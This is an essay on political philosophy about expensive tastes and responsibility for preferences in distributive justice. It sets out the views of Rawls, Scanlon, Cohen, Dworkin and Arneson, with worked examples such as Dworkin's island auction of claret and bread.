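# Expensive Tastes and Responsibility for Cultivated Preferences in Distributive Justice

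## Rawls and Scanlon on leaving preferences out of the measure

An expensive taste is a preference whose holder needs more resources than other people to reach the same level of welfare. The simplest response to someone with such a taste is that tastes have no bearing on shares, so it makes no difference whether she cultivated the taste or grew up with it. John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms of the modern debate, held a view of this kind. He defended it in detail after an economist pointed out one of its odder consequences.

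### The wine drinker and the haemophiliac

Rawls wanted society to arrange its economic inequalities so that they benefit the least advantaged. He proposed to identify the least advantaged by counting primary goods, which people need whatever they want from life: rights and liberties, opportunities, powers of office, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, pointed out that this measure treats two people with the same income as equally well off, even if one is satisfied with water and soy flour while the other is desperate without plovers' eggs and clarets made before the phylloxera insect ruined the French vineyards in the nineteenth century.

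Arrow was asking how anyone can compare the satisfactions of different people, though this reads like a plea for the wine drinker. A person's choices show only the order in which she ranks her options. Any set of numbers that preserves the order fits her choices equally well, so they don't reveal how much satisfaction she gets, or provide a scale for comparing it with anyone else's. Rawls needs less information than a utilitarian who adds satisfactions together, since he has to rank people as better or worse off but doesn't have to measure the gaps between them. He still needs that ranking, and he gets it by ignoring what people do with their goods.

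Arrow thought that some such restriction was probably essential, but he objected to what it leaves out. As a more serious example than the plovers' eggs, he gave a haemophiliac, who at that time needed about $4,000 of coagulant therapy a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as anyone else. If an equal income does not make him an equal, Rawls has to add health to the list of primary goods. Someone must then decide how much wealth makes up for a given loss of health, and people with different preferences will decide differently, which is the difficulty the list was meant to avoid.

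### Responsibility for ends

Rawls replied nine years later in *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), treating medical needs and expensive tastes separately. He put medical needs aside by assuming that all citizens have physical and mental capacities within a normal range, and suggested that legislators might settle how much to spend on ordinary health care. He admitted that if even this proved unworkable, the idea of primary goods might have to be abandoned. He addressed tastes directly, using the example of one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes.

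Rawls grants that equal incomes will leave the wine drinker and the bean eater unequally satisfied, but he denies that this is an objection by itself. A critic must also show that it is unreasonable, if not unjust, to hold people responsible for their preferences and let them manage as best they can. Rawls thought a critic could show this only by treating preferences as cravings that simply happen to people. In his theory, citizens have some part in forming their ends, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good is one of the two moral powers that make them citizens (the other is a sense of justice). Each of the two could see over the years roughly what income to expect and could fit her wants to it. The bean eater presumably did so. Giving her less now, to spare the wine drinker the results of poor foresight or self-discipline, would be unfair to her.

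The example rests on what Rawls called a social division of responsibility. Citizens as a collective body maintain the equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and provide everyone with a fair share of the other primary goods. As individuals, they adjust their aims to the means they can expect. Once the collective responsibility is met, the strength of a want adds nothing to a claim, just as the strength of a conviction does not show that it is true. Rawls applied this to lifelong commitments as well as passing wishes. He used religious toleration as an illustration, since a believer who detests a rival faith unusually strongly does not have a better case for restricting it.

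The argument rests on three conditions. First, citizens must be able to regulate their preferences in light of the shares they expect. Second, the public must be able to apply the measure. Rawls thought income far more promising here than happiness, because people with opposed ideals will not agree in practice on how to compare their success in life, let alone on what their ways of life are worth. Third, citizens must accept, at least implicitly, that they are in charge of their ends. Otherwise they will be less willing to take on the responsibility that Rawls assigns to them.

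The case for leaving preferences out of the measure mixes two defences. The first appeals to control. People can shape their own tastes, so an expensive taste is something like a lapse, and the person who has it should bear its cost. The remarks about foresight and self-discipline seem to express this defence. The second appeals to accountability. It is fair to hold people to the result, however they came by their wants, because everyone knows the rules, the share is public, and people have a lifetime to plan around it. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, noticed a shift between the two. In a 1986 typescript, Rawls put less weight on control, though still some, and more on the claim that it is appropriate to hold people accountable.

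Cohen mentions a person who prefers plovers' eggs to hens' eggs because her family served them in her childhood, and her case shows the difference. If control is what matters, she has an excuse, at least until she has had a fair chance to unlearn the preference. She has no complaint under the accountability view as long as she can run her life on an ordinary income, even if she has to go without the eggs and misses them.

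So only the accountability reading supports rejecting every claim based on a taste, whether or not the person chose it. An argument from control supports rejecting only claims based on tastes that people could have avoided. Cohen drew this narrower conclusion. He agreed that expensive tastes are a decisive objection to equality of welfare, the view that shares are fair when everyone reaches the same level of welfare. But he denied that they justify using primary goods as the measure instead, because an egalitarian can compensate people for only those welfare deficits that do not result from their choices.

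### Effort and taste

Cohen also questioned Rawls's consistency. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls declined to reward people for trying hard. He wrote that the effort a person is willing to make is influenced by her natural abilities and the alternatives open to her. The better endowed are more likely to strive, and there seems to be no way to discount for their good fortune. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick took Rawls to mean that circumstances wholly determine effort, and asked how such an unexalted picture of human beings could support a theory about their dignity. Cohen thought this was a misreading, which Nozick had made more plausible by cutting the quotation short. On Cohen's reading, Rawls held that effort is partly to a person's credit and partly luck, but that nobody can separate the two. Cohen replied that not knowing how much to reward effort is a poor reason for not rewarding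 it at all.

In the passage on tastes, Rawls says that citizens have "some part" in forming their preferences. Yet people who are partly responsible for their effort get no reward for it, while people who are partly responsible for an expensive taste must bear its full cost. Suppose half of a nurse's extra effort is her own doing, and half of a gourmet's taste is his. The nurse gets no credit for her half, but the gourmet pays for his whole taste, including the half that was luck. Rawls might say instead that people are wholly responsible for their tastes, but then Cohen wonders why people who only partly govern how hard they work should wholly govern what they come to like.

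The control reading seems to me to face an effectively decisive objection. Rawls would need some reason to think that people have more control over their tastes than over their effort, and he offers none.

The accountability reading is more defensible. On that reading, Rawls is not judging what anyone deserves. The nurse's extra effort and the gourmet's extra longing do not enlarge their claims, because claims of justice between citizens rest on what they need as citizens, and neither desert nor desire is such a need. Rawls drew this contrast himself. A teacher may properly consider conscientious effort, and a friend choosing a birthday present may consider what will please, but neither consideration belongs in the distribution of primary goods. "Penalty" is therefore the wrong word for the gourmet's situation, since an ordinary share looks like a penalty only to someone who already takes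 equal welfare as the starting point.

This answer would require Rawls to give up the talk of self-discipline, which did much to make the ruling attractive, and he would still have to rely partly on control. Accountability requires that people can adapt their tastes from now on, even if they did not choose them in the past. Adapting takes effort, which by Rawls's own account depends partly on endowment and circumstance. Some people will fit their wants to their means without much trouble, while others will struggle for years and fail, so a smaller version of Cohen's asymmetry returns. A second problem is that Rawls asks people to adjust to their "present and foreseeable situation", but someone whose cheap pleasure later becomes expensive could not have foreseen the change when she formed the taste.

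### What goods do for people

Amartya Sen criticized primary goods on different grounds. He and Rawls both rejected utility as a measure, as Robeyns recalls in *On G. A. Cohen's "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice"*, but in his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979) Sen argued that Rawls had replaced it with the wrong thing. People differ in their bodies and situations, so they need different amounts of goods to satisfy the same needs. Counting goods alone leads, in a phrase Cohen quotes, to a "partially blind morality". With food, for example, Rawls would look at how much a person has, someone who measures welfare would look at the satisfaction she gets from eating, and Sen would look at how well nourished she is. Sen called what he was looking for "capability", meaning what a person is able to do. Cohen objected that the word fits badly, since goods also benefit people in ways other than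 enabling them to act.

None of this gives much support to the wine drinker's claim. Sen distrusted felt satisfaction because people adjust their expectations to their conditions, and a person who has learned to be content in hardship should not lose her claim to help. It would be strange if someone could gain a claim by learning to be miserable on good ordinary food. Sen's objection does support the haemophiliac's claim, and there Rawls largely gave way, writing in a footnote that an index of basic capabilities might prove an essential complement to primary goods. He had little choice, because his argument that people can form and revise their ends does not apply to haemophilia.

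It is harder to distinguish a disability from an expensive taste in some cases. Arrow also described someone who gets little pleasure from anything because of psychological or physical limitations. This could be called a disability or a very expensive taste for ordinary contentment. We cannot settle which it is by counting goods, and we can use a list of capabilities to settle it only after deciding which shortfalls are serious.

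### Ranking interests by urgency

T. M. Scanlon had already worked on that decision, and Rawls said he had brought his own account of responsibility into line with Scanlon's. In *Preference and urgency* (Scanlon, 1975; reprinted in Scanlon, 2003), Scanlon starts from the thought that any moral theory must compare different people's benefits and sacrifices unless it treats some system of rights as needing no defence. He calls a standard of comparison subjective if it rests solely on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He argued that subjective standards lead to strongly counterintuitive judgments about how morally urgent people's claims are.

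Scanlon's best-known case, which Cohen quotes, is a man who would go without a decent diet in order to build a monument to his god. Scanlon held that the man's claim to help with the monument is weaker than his claim to help in getting enough to eat, even if both would burden other people equally. He allowed that there might be some claim in both cases. Because the man cares about the monument at least as much as about eating properly, and the burden on others is assumed to be the same, the difference in strength must come from the content of the two interests.

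Scanlon's approach gives little weight to a taste for old claret, however intense. Unlike a measure that looks only at goods, it gives the haemophiliac grounds for a claim, because safety from bleeding is an urgent interest for anyone. That makes it a better basis for rejecting the wine drinker's claim than Rawls's list of primary goods alone.

Scanlon acknowledged that people appear to use objective criteria, but that the reasons for doing so seem inconclusive and possibly circular. The reasoning could be circular if food ranks above monuments because it is more urgent, and the evidence that it is more urgent is that people rank it higher. Rawls pointed to a way out that Scanlon had described, in which the ranking is constructed for moral argument and has authority because people with different preferences can all accept it. Rawls placed primary goods close to that idea. The difficulty is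 then getting everyone to accept the ranking, since the monument builder must accept one that places food above his monument to his god.

### Whether the origin of a taste matters

Scanlon did not think choice could fully explain why expensive tastes might carry no claim. Nobody can acquire a preference at will, but a person can in a sense manufacture a strong or costly one over time. If choice were the whole explanation, the history of a preference ought to affect the claim for help in satisfying it. Scanlon did not think the strength of that claim depended on whether an intense interest came from a conscious decision or grew almost unnoticed out of chance encounters. He allowed that history may be relevant if the person comes to regard the interest as a crippling obsession and wants help in getting rid of it.

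Scanlon explained the appeal of talking about choice by arguing that an interest people could take up by choice is one they might never have had. Such an interest is therefore peripheral from an objective point of view, however important it is to the person who has it, and peripheral interests do not call for urgent attention. This conclusion also applies to people who never chose their interest, because it is still the kind that someone could have chosen.

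Cohen replied by comparing two people with an expensive interest that no one can extinguish after acquiring it. One chose to develop it, fully aware of what it would cost. The other acquired it unawares, or developed it before it became expensive for reasons no one could have foreseen. Cohen thought the second person deserves more sympathy and favour. We might say that charity requires us to help the first person, but it is much harder to say that justice does.

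The comparison isolates the origin of a taste about as cleanly as the monument example isolates its content, and it makes Scanlon's unqualified denial difficult to maintain. But even if deliberately acquiring a taste weakens a claim, the unlucky person's claim may not have been strong. Scanlon could answer that both claims are weak, or that the difference is a matter of sympathy and not of justice. Cohen's contrast between charity and justice denies this, but it states his judgement without arguing for it. The example is a stronger objection to Rawls, whose view makes accountability fair because people have notice and can adjust. Someone with a taste that nobody can unlearn, at a price that nobody could predict, has almost no notice and little ability to adjust, although she can still budget around her share.

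Cohen also attacked the step from "peripheral" to "not urgent". Scanlon had looked for an interest that people might or might not have but that would still ground urgent claims. Religion was the obvious candidate, but he set it aside because he thought religion, or something like it, has a central place in anyone's life. Cohen asked how that something must resemble religion. If it must matter greatly to the person, Scanlon is relying on the subjective ordering he meant to avoid. If the resemblance must be objective, Cohen could find nothing relevantly similar in every normal life.

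That is a good dilemma, but Scanlon's remark was about religious people's claim not to be interfered with. A believer may have an urgent claim that nobody stop him building and a much weaker one that others pay for the stone. Cohen saw no glaring oddity even in a believer's claim to public subsidy, given that everyone should be equally able to worship as they choose. He thought the claim would lapse only if the religion required the monument because it was expensive, since the believer would not then wish that it cost less. He took this qualification from Scanlon's separate case of religious guilt.

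Cohen and Scanlon disagree less than these exchanges suggest, because Cohen accepted that a judge needs objective assessment to decide what counts as an advantage and how large it is. He wanted her also to ask how the disadvantage came about. But he counted welfare among the advantages, so for him the wine drinker's distress is a real loss, and the judge has to find out whether the drinker brought it on himself. Scanlon would have her look at what the man is distressed about, and if it is wine, she need not ask how he came to want it.

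## Dworkin on equal resources and paying the price of one's tastes

Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher of law, also rejected the wine drinker's claim, but he did not need to rank wine below food to do so. A larger share for one person means smaller shares for others, and Dworkin asked which shares those others are entitled to keep. In the first half of *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) argued that comparing people's welfare cannot settle this question, whether welfare means enjoyment or the satisfaction of preferences. In the second half, he proposed to settle it with an auction.

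### The father's will

The essay opens with a wealthy man drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, a third hopes for an expensive political career, a fourth is a poet with humble needs, and a fifth is a sculptor who uses expensive materials. If the father wants them to have equal welfare, he will leave them different sums. If he wants them to have equal resources, and they already have about the same wealth, he may well divide the estate evenly.

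Dworkin grants that equal welfare has an immediate appeal. Money matters for what it brings to a life, so equalising bank balances without looking at the lives seems to mistake the means for the end. Equal welfare would also explain why most people think the blind child should get more, since he needs more to reach the same welfare. But the playboy needs more too, and few people think his "champagne tastes" entitle him to it. Dworkin places the politician and the sculptor somewhere in between.

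A welfare egalitarian could make an exception for tastes in drink. Dworkin did not rule this out at the start. He set aside the practical worry that officials could never trace a shortfall in welfare to its source, and asked whether equal welfare would be worth having even if a society could achieve it perfectly.

### Which satisfactions to count

Suppose welfare is success in getting what one wants, and that this includes political preferences about what other people should get. A bigot dislikes seeing black people do as well as white people, so officials who counted all his preferences would have to raise his share to make up for his disappointment, which nobody would accept. Dworkin argued that meritocrats, and even egalitarians who favour the wrong kind of equality, should not be compensated either, since a society cannot treat its principles of justice as one more preference and compensate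 people for disagreeing with them. Counting political preferences would also favour selfish people over benevolent ones, who already get some satisfaction from seeing poverty reduced.

People also care about the state of the world. Dworkin's Charles is distressed when the government builds a useful dam that wipes out a small fish, the snail darter. He cares so little about anything else that only a vast sum, which he could spend on lobbying, would bring him back to the general level of welfare. Dworkin thought that Charles was owed a vote and a fair hearing, but no money. Charles never set out to acquire his conviction, so Dworkin had refused to compensate someone for an expensive commitment he did not choose even before turning to deliberately cultivated tastes.

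The remaining measures are enjoyment and success in one's own life, and Dworkin objected that people value these to different degrees. Two scholars may both care about creative work, while only one would give up company and reputation for it. If officials make the two equal in enjoyment, they may make them unequal in what one of them values much more. This is a good argument against measuring a person's share by enjoyment alone, but it does not show that enjoyment should count for nothing. Dworkin himself says that pain makes life worse for almost everyone.

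### Louis and fair shares

Louis starts with ordinary tastes. He comes to think that a life with ancient claret and plovers' eggs would be better, and he trains himself until he needs them to reach an ordinary level of welfare. A society committed to equal welfare would then have to give him more. Clayton (2000) points out in *The Resources of Liberal Equality* that it could do so only by lowering everyone else's welfare.

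Rawls described his wine drinker as short of foresight or self-discipline, but Louis has plenty of both. He cultivated his tastes deliberately, for a reason he thinks good. If he had cared only about enjoyment, he would have had little reason to begin unless he expected other people to pay. Clayton thinks an egalitarian need not condemn Louis for this and need only decline to make others finance it, and that Louis must accept the lower welfare that results from his tastes.

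Dworkin denied that Louis's choice to cultivate his taste could by itself explain refusing him extra resources. He agreed that "Louis has a choice", in words that Cohen quotes, because nothing instilled the taste in him against his will. But Louis can admit this and still ask why a society that cares about equal welfare should leave him worse off than everyone else. The natural answer is that he would be taking more than his fair share. Dworkin thought this answer relies on an idea of what belongs to Louis and to other people before anyone asks how much welfare they get from it, and that it would take great "ingenuity" to explain the refusal without such an idea. Anyone who accepts that idea already has a different theory of equality, in which welfare no longer determines people's shares.

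Dworkin also doubted that choosing to cultivate an expensive taste is enough reason to deny someone extra resources. He gives the example of Jude, who cultivates a more expensive taste but still needs fewer resources than other people.

Cohen replied that part of the argument is trivially true. Anyone who refuses Louis must think that granting his demand would give him more than his fair share. But it does not follow that we must define fair shares without mentioning welfare. We could say that shares are fair when they give people equal opportunity for welfare, meaning equally good chances of it, and each person bears the results of her own choices. The philosopher Richard Arneson had worked out such a view. On it, Louis had the same chances as everyone else and used up some of them by making himself harder to please. His neighbours can refuse him because meeting his demand would reduce their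 own opportunities.

I think this reply succeeds against the argument as Dworkin put it. Louis gets no compensation under either theory, so his case gives no reason to choose between them. But Cohen takes on a commitment that Dworkin avoids. Anyone who denies Louis compensation because he had the same opportunities as others must be willing to compensate people whose tastes gave them fewer opportunities through no fault of their own.

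### What people can reasonably regret

Earlier in the essay, Dworkin had reached the same conclusion about fair shares by considering what makes a life go well overall. Jack and Jill are both healthy and reasonably successful in their work, with equal resources and about the same day-to-day enjoyment. Jack, who has spent time looking at genre paintings, thinks that any life fully engaged in projects has great value, including that of a busy peasant who leaves nothing behind. Jill, influenced by Nietzsche, thinks such a life is a failure. Jack will therefore rate the success of his own life high, and Jill will rate hers low. Dworkin saw no reason to transfer money from Jack to Jill, because they live in much the same way and differ mainly in their beliefs about what makes any life valuable.

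Dworkin proposed using *reasonable* regret to distinguish people whose lives go badly from people who have demanding views about what makes a life good. A person can reasonably regret not living a normal life span, but not failing to live as long as Methuselah. Similarly, she can reasonably regret having less than her fair share of the world's resources, but not lacking an unfairly large share. This is a problem for the welfare egalitarian, who must know what people's fair shares are before he can measure how well their lives are going. If he assumes that fair shares are equal and then moves resources from Jack to Jill to make their lives equally successful, he leaves Jack with less than he assumed Jack was entitled to.

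Dworkin argued that we cannot define a fair share as whatever share leaves everyone with equal amounts to reasonably regret. He considered a version of Jack who has grand ambitions and will always wish he had more. To find out how much of Jack's regret is reasonable, we have to compare his life with the one he would lead on a fair share. Suppose we guess that a fair share would give him another million dollars. The guess is right only if Jack, with the extra million, would have no more to reasonably regret than other people would with what remained. To check that, we need another baseline, perhaps one that gives him two million more, and then another to check that one. Trial and error does not help, because we could not recognise the right distribution even if we found it.

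Cohen found the steps of this argument hard to assess and did not contest them. He asked why, if we need an independent theory of fair shares, it could not again be equality of opportunity for welfare. Whether that works depends on what welfare means. If it means enjoyment or the satisfaction of preferences, a judge can fix everyone's fair share first and then measure regret against it. If it means the overall success of a life, she cannot compare people's opportunities without knowing what they could reasonably regret, so the regress returns.

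Cohen set overall success aside as too hard to handle, so he can take the first option and rely on enjoyment or preference satisfaction. But people value these to different degrees, and an equal chance of enjoyment is worth less to an ascetic than to someone who lives for pleasure. Cohen's measure counts resources as well as welfare, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### The auction

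Under equality of resources, shares are fair when no one prefers another person's bundle of resources to her own, after correction for handicaps and lack of talent. Dworkin called this comparison the envy test, though it doesn't concern the emotion of envy. He imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who start with equal amounts of money and bid for everything on it until the market clears. Since they all have the same budget and face the same prices, anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it instead.

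Suppose three islanders with 100 shells each hold an auction for the island's 30 bottles of claret and 60 loaves of bread. One islander wants only claret and the other two want only bread. The claret lover spends all his shells on the 30 bottles, and the bread lovers each spend theirs on 30 loaves. Then one of the bread lovers switches to claret, and they hold the auction again.

| | Before the change | After the change |
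|---|---|---|
| Price of a bottle | 3⅓ shells | 6⅔ shells |
| Price of a loaf | 3⅓ shells | 1⅔ shells |
| First claret lover | 30 bottles | 15 bottles |
| Convert | 30 loaves | 15 bottles |
| Remaining bread lover | 30 loaves | 60 loaves |

Nobody envies anyone else's bundle in either case. The two claret lovers end up with identical bundles and have no use for 60 loaves, and the bread lover does not want their wine. Yet the first claret lover has lost half his wine because someone else's taste changed, and the bread lover has twice as much bread, though he did nothing to get it.

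Dworkin considers this result fair because he thinks a resource's price measures how much other people want it. *Dworkin on Equality* (2017), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, explains that he wanted shares to respond to the tastes of both the people who get a resource and those who go without it. Giving everyone the same amount of everything would ignore their tastes, while giving everyone whatever their plans required would let people with expensive plans take far more than people with modest ones. In an auction, people get what they want at a price that reflects how much others wanted it, so a tiny apartment in Manhattan can be worth as much as a large farm in Wyoming.

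When the first claret lover originally got his 30 bottles, he took nothing the others on the island cared about. He spent 100 shells on them only because he had no other use for shells. After the conversion, every bottle he drinks is one the convert goes without, and giving him back his 30 would leave the convert with none. If a stranger who loved claret had swum ashore with 100 shells of his own, few people would tell the stranger to stick to bread because the first drinker was used to having the wine to himself. The first claret lover was entitled to an equal share of the island, and how much wine he can buy with that share depends on what the others want.

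This seems to me the best part of Dworkin's case. It gives a clearer reason for holding people to the cost of their tastes than Rawls's remarks about self-discipline, because the cost consists of what other people give up. It also applies to both Louis and the first claret lover, although only Louis did anything to make his taste expensive. Dworkin can agree with a critic that the first claret lover has simply had bad luck in what his preference costs, but deny that this gives him a claim, since any compensation would have to come out of shares that are already fair.

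The example makes the measurement look more exact than it is. I assumed that each islander wants only one good and spends everything on it, so the market clears at only one set of prices. In ordinary cases there may be several. Pomona College's notes describe two people, Bob and John, who divide six baskets of eggs and six bottles of wine. In both of two equal divisions, Bob gets four baskets and John gets two, but Bob gets one bottle and John five in the first, while Bob gets two and John four in the second. The notes suggest that this may be welcome, because equality is easier to reach if many distributions count as equal. But it also makes it harder to say that prices measure what John gives up because of Bob's tastes, since John gets four or five bottles depending on which set of prices they use.

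Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, objected that Dworkin makes the envy test and the auction look conceptually connected when they are not. The islanders could pass the test without bidding if each took 10 bottles and 20 loaves, since nobody can envy a bundle identical to her own. But that division gives the claret lover bread he does not want and the bread lovers wine they do not want. Clayton notes that Dworkin treated the envy test as necessary but not sufficient for equal shares, because a division can pass it and still be arbitrary in ways that justice rules out. The auction is useful for choosing among the divisions that pass.

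### Insurance against handicap

An auction can distribute wine and land but not eyesight. People also fall ill or fail in business after the auction, and they may well then prefer someone else's position to their own. Dworkin distinguished option luck, which results from a deliberate gamble, from brute luck, which does not result from a risk the person could have avoided. Clayton illustrates the difference with two well-informed people who have equal resources and an equal chance of developing a debilitating condition later in life. Both develop it, but only one has bought insurance. Many people would say that justice does not require compensating the other, who had the same chance to insure and kept the money.

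Someone blind from birth never had the chance to insure against blindness. According to Pomona College's notes, an insurer who knew about her blindness would charge more than the cost of her care, so the policy would be useless to her. Dworkin therefore asks how much cover an average member of society would have bought if nobody had known who had the condition. The state then collects the premiums from everyone and makes the payments. Clayton adds that the imagined buyers are well informed and have equal resources to spend, and that the scheme also covers a lack of talents that earn money. The scheme limits what the blind person receives, because people with other uses for their money will not spend all of it on insurance. She never chose her level of cover, but Dworkin thought the scheme was as close as a society could get to turning her brute luck into option luck.

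In a footnote referring to a 1987 article by Larry Alexander and Maimon Schwarzschild, Cohen asked why Louis, or the first claret lover, could not have an insurance policy too. Cohen had asked Dworkin about people who are gloomy by temperament, and Dworkin had suggested compensating them if they would have insured against turning out that way. If that matters, Cohen wrote, it should also matter that a person might have insured against ending up with tastes that happen to be expensive.

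Dworkin's answer depends on what the insurance buyers know. They know what they value, unlike the people in Rawls's thought experiment, who choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are or what they want from life. Dworkin's buyers need this knowledge because a person who has no idea what she wants to do with her life cannot say how much insuring her sight would be worth to her. It also means that someone who already knows he loves claret cannot insure against loving it, just as someone who is already blind cannot insure against blindness.

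Cohen pointed out that the policy against gloom does not fit this account. People can insure against a gloomy temperament only if they do not know whether they have one, so Dworkin has hidden part of their personalities from them after all. He then needs a reason to hide temperaments but not tastes. People need to know their plans, which is a reason to reveal their ambitions to them, but that reason hardly applies to a fondness for a particular drink that plays no part in anyone's plans.

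The answer also fails to cover price, because the first claret lover can know that he loves claret without knowing whether a neighbour will come to love it too. Suppose that the bread lover has sold him insurance against this, and pays him 50 shells when the neighbour converts. The first claret lover now bids 150 shells against the convert's 100, and gets 18 bottles while the convert gets 12. The bread lover still buys all 60 loaves with his remaining 50 shells, because nobody else bids for bread. The convert bears the whole cost of the payment, though he had no part in the policy, and would now prefer the first claret lover's bundle to his own.

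If all three had been able to buy such policies, Dworkin could accept the result, because he counts insurance as part of a person's bundle. But then he has to explain why the state should pay out on imaginary policies for blindness and not on this one. The arithmetic partly explains this, because when supply is fixed, money paid to one person for an expensive taste may come from other people who have the same taste. This would not hold where extra money leads people to produce more wine, and I doubt that it justifies refusing such policies in general. If the state did imagine policies for everything that affects how much welfare people get from their resources, the difference between equal resources and equal welfare would start to disappear. The economist John Roemer later offered a theorem to show that this difference must disappear.

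### The person and her circumstances

Dworkin also had a broader reason for treating blindness and a love of claret differently. He wanted distribution to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", as quoted in a review of *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000). People may have different amounts because they save more or choose cheaper pleasures, but not because some were born with more talent. This requires separating a person from her circumstances. Dworkin counted tastes and ambitions as part of the person, and physical and mental powers as part of her circumstances. He made an exception for cravings that people wish they did not have.

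In another passage that Cohen discusses, Dworkin drew the line between a person and her circumstances somewhat differently. The person includes the beliefs and attitudes that define what a successful life would be for her, and her circumstances include whatever in her body, mind or personality helps or hinders that success. The case of Jack and Jill helps to explain the argument for this version. Jill uses her convictions to judge whether her life is going well. If we treated them as part of her circumstances, her high standards would count as a kind of handicap, and she could claim money from Jack because she had read Nietzsche.

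The line also lets people decide for themselves what counts as a disadvantage. Clayton gives the example of someone who takes low-paid work because she wants to serve others. She has less money than a person who took a lucrative job, but has no complaint as long as she does not prefer that person's combination of work and income. Officials can apply this test without ranking the two ways of life or finding out which brings more satisfaction.

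Cohen thought Dworkin's line between tastes and powers was plausible only because it seems to separate what people choose from what they do not. Dworkin describes a person as forming her ambitions with a sense of what those ambitions cost others, given equal economic power at the start. But people do not form all their tastes, and they form some of their powers, for example by practising. Dworkin also moves between deciding what sort of life to *pursue* and deciding what sort of life one *wants*. Most people can decide which career to follow, but often not which career they would prefer.

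Dworkin answered in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), a collection of his papers on equality, by distinguishing causal from consequential responsibility. As Clayton explains, the first concerns what caused a disadvantage and the second concerns who should bear its cost. Cohen denies Louis compensation because Louis caused his own taste. Dworkin can admit that another person did nothing to cause her taste and still hold that she should bear its cost, since otherwise other people would have to. This is the better defence of his position, but it means giving up the idea that people are responsible for their tastes because they formed them. He then has to rely on the arguments from convictions and from fair prices, neither of which covers every case.

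Cheerfulness is one such case. It is not a belief about what makes a life successful, so Dworkin should place it among a person's circumstances. But Cohen observed that cheerfulness also makes failure less sad, and that its main value is not in helping people achieve their aims. A gloomy person may be just as good at getting what she wants as a cheerful one and still feel much worse. If Dworkin compensates her for that, he is compensating her for low welfare.

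Cohen's other case concerns work and leisure. Adrian can earn a living doing something he enjoys because other people want to buy what he makes, while nobody wants what Claude would enjoy making. Dworkin counts a satisfying occupation as a resource, so Claude has a claim to redress on top of any claim based on his lower income. But Dworkin gives Claude no redress if his hobby is expensive because few people share it, while Adrian's is cheap because it is popular and manufacturers can supply it on a large scale.

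Dworkin could avoid the contrast by no longer counting occupations as resources, but Cohen argued that Dworkin would then lose his explanation of why the islanders may not bid for one another's labour. The explanation is that talented people would have to pay so much to control their own time that they would envy the work and income of people with less talent, which is an objection only if a person's work counts as part of her bundle. Dworkin might say instead that talents are circumstances and hobbies are not, but Claude may be as talented as Adrian, and what Claude can earn from work he enjoys depends on other people's preferences, just as the price of his hobby does.

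## Asking whether the taste was chosen

Dworkin would deny compensation both to Louis, who trained himself to need claret, and to a man who never had any say in loving it. Many egalitarians would instead compensate people for expensive tastes they could not help having, but not for those they chose. Philosophers call this approach luck egalitarianism, a family of views that treat inequality as unjust when it comes from luck and acceptable when it comes from responsible choice. Roemer and Trannoy (2014), in *Equality of Opportunity*, credit the name to Elizabeth Anderson, one of the view's critics.

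Cohen traced the egalitarian impulse to a dislike of brute luck and exploitation, by which he meant taking unfair advantage of someone. He compared a kidney patient who needs dialysis with a man who buys his food at Fortnum's, an expensive London grocer, because he cannot be bothered to walk to the street market. Both may need twice the usual resources to reach an ordinary level of welfare. If other people make up the shopper's shortfall, they pay for waste he could easily have avoided, and Cohen thought egalitarians should condemn that as exploitative. On this view, equality itself is a reason to refuse the shopper, whereas the cost of meeting the patient's needs in full may limit how far society can pursue equality.

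Most people are harder to classify. Cohen mentions grumpy people, who need extra resources to become even a bit cheerful. They may deserve blame or pity, and a luck egalitarian needs some way to tell which.

### Equal prospects at the start of adult life

A person can end up with less welfare than her neighbour without having grounds for complaint. She may have gambled and lost, or devoted herself to saving whales while he looked after himself. She may also have deliberately acquired an expensive taste that would stand up to informed reflection no better than the taste it replaced. Arneson (1989) used these cases in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* to argue against equality of welfare. He thought it fitting that people bear the foreseeable consequences of their voluntary choices, even if they have done nothing wrong. He concluded that egalitarians should equalise people's opportunities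 for welfare instead.

Arneson defined welfare as the satisfaction of a person's self-interested preferences, weighted by their importance to her. He counted the preferences she would have if she thought calmly and clearly with full information, but he allowed for habits that will not change. Suppose that on reflection she would prefer Shelley's poetry to cheap wine, but she is unlikely ever to lose her love of cheap wine. A friend who cares only about her welfare should probably give her the wine. Arneson called the preference for poetry "first-best" and the preference that allows for her fixed character "second-best", and he measured opportunities by second-best preferences. A taste for claret that someone cannot lose therefore still counts, even if she would be better off without it.

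Arneson compared two people's chances by imagining a decision tree for each. The tree begins with the choices a person faces as she enters adult life. Each choice may lead to several outcomes, with known probabilities, and each outcome leads to further choices, until the tree contains every complete life she might lead. Two people have equivalent trees if the best course of action open to each has the same expected welfare, the second-best courses also match, and so on.

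Suppose Mira can learn a trade for a certain 60 units of welfare, or start a business with equal chances of 90 and 10, for an expected value of 50. Tomas can stay on the family farm for a certain 50, or go on the stage with a 75% chance of 70 and a 25% chance of 30, for an expected value of 60. Either could also cultivate a taste for fine claret and live on an ordinary income, with an expected value of 40. Their options are very different, but their decision trees are equivalent, with expected values of 60, 50 and 40. If Mira cultivates the taste, she has no claim to be brought back up to 60. But if Ilse reaches adulthood already unable to enjoy anything cheaper than claret, and her best option is worth 40, she does have a claim because she had a worse start.

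Equivalent decision trees would not be enough if Tomas could not work out the odds, or lacked the willpower to follow the best plan. Arneson therefore required options to be *effectively* equivalent. This condition is met if people have equivalent options and are equally good at choosing among them and carrying out their choices. It is also met if better options exactly offset weaker abilities, or if people have equivalent options and are themselves responsible for their unequal abilities. If nobody could reasonably expect Tomas to see that the stage is the better bet, society should improve his prospects on the farm from 50 to 60.

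Such help can take forms other than money. In a postscript written in 1995, Arneson's examples were guardrails at cliff edges, compulsory saving for old age and, in some cases, bans on dangerous recreational drugs. He also admitted that it may be unclear how much prudence society can reasonably expect of someone, because it is hard to separate the prudence a person was born with from the prudence she has earned by working on her character. Rawls gave a similar reason for not rewarding effort, and the difficulty is just as serious here.

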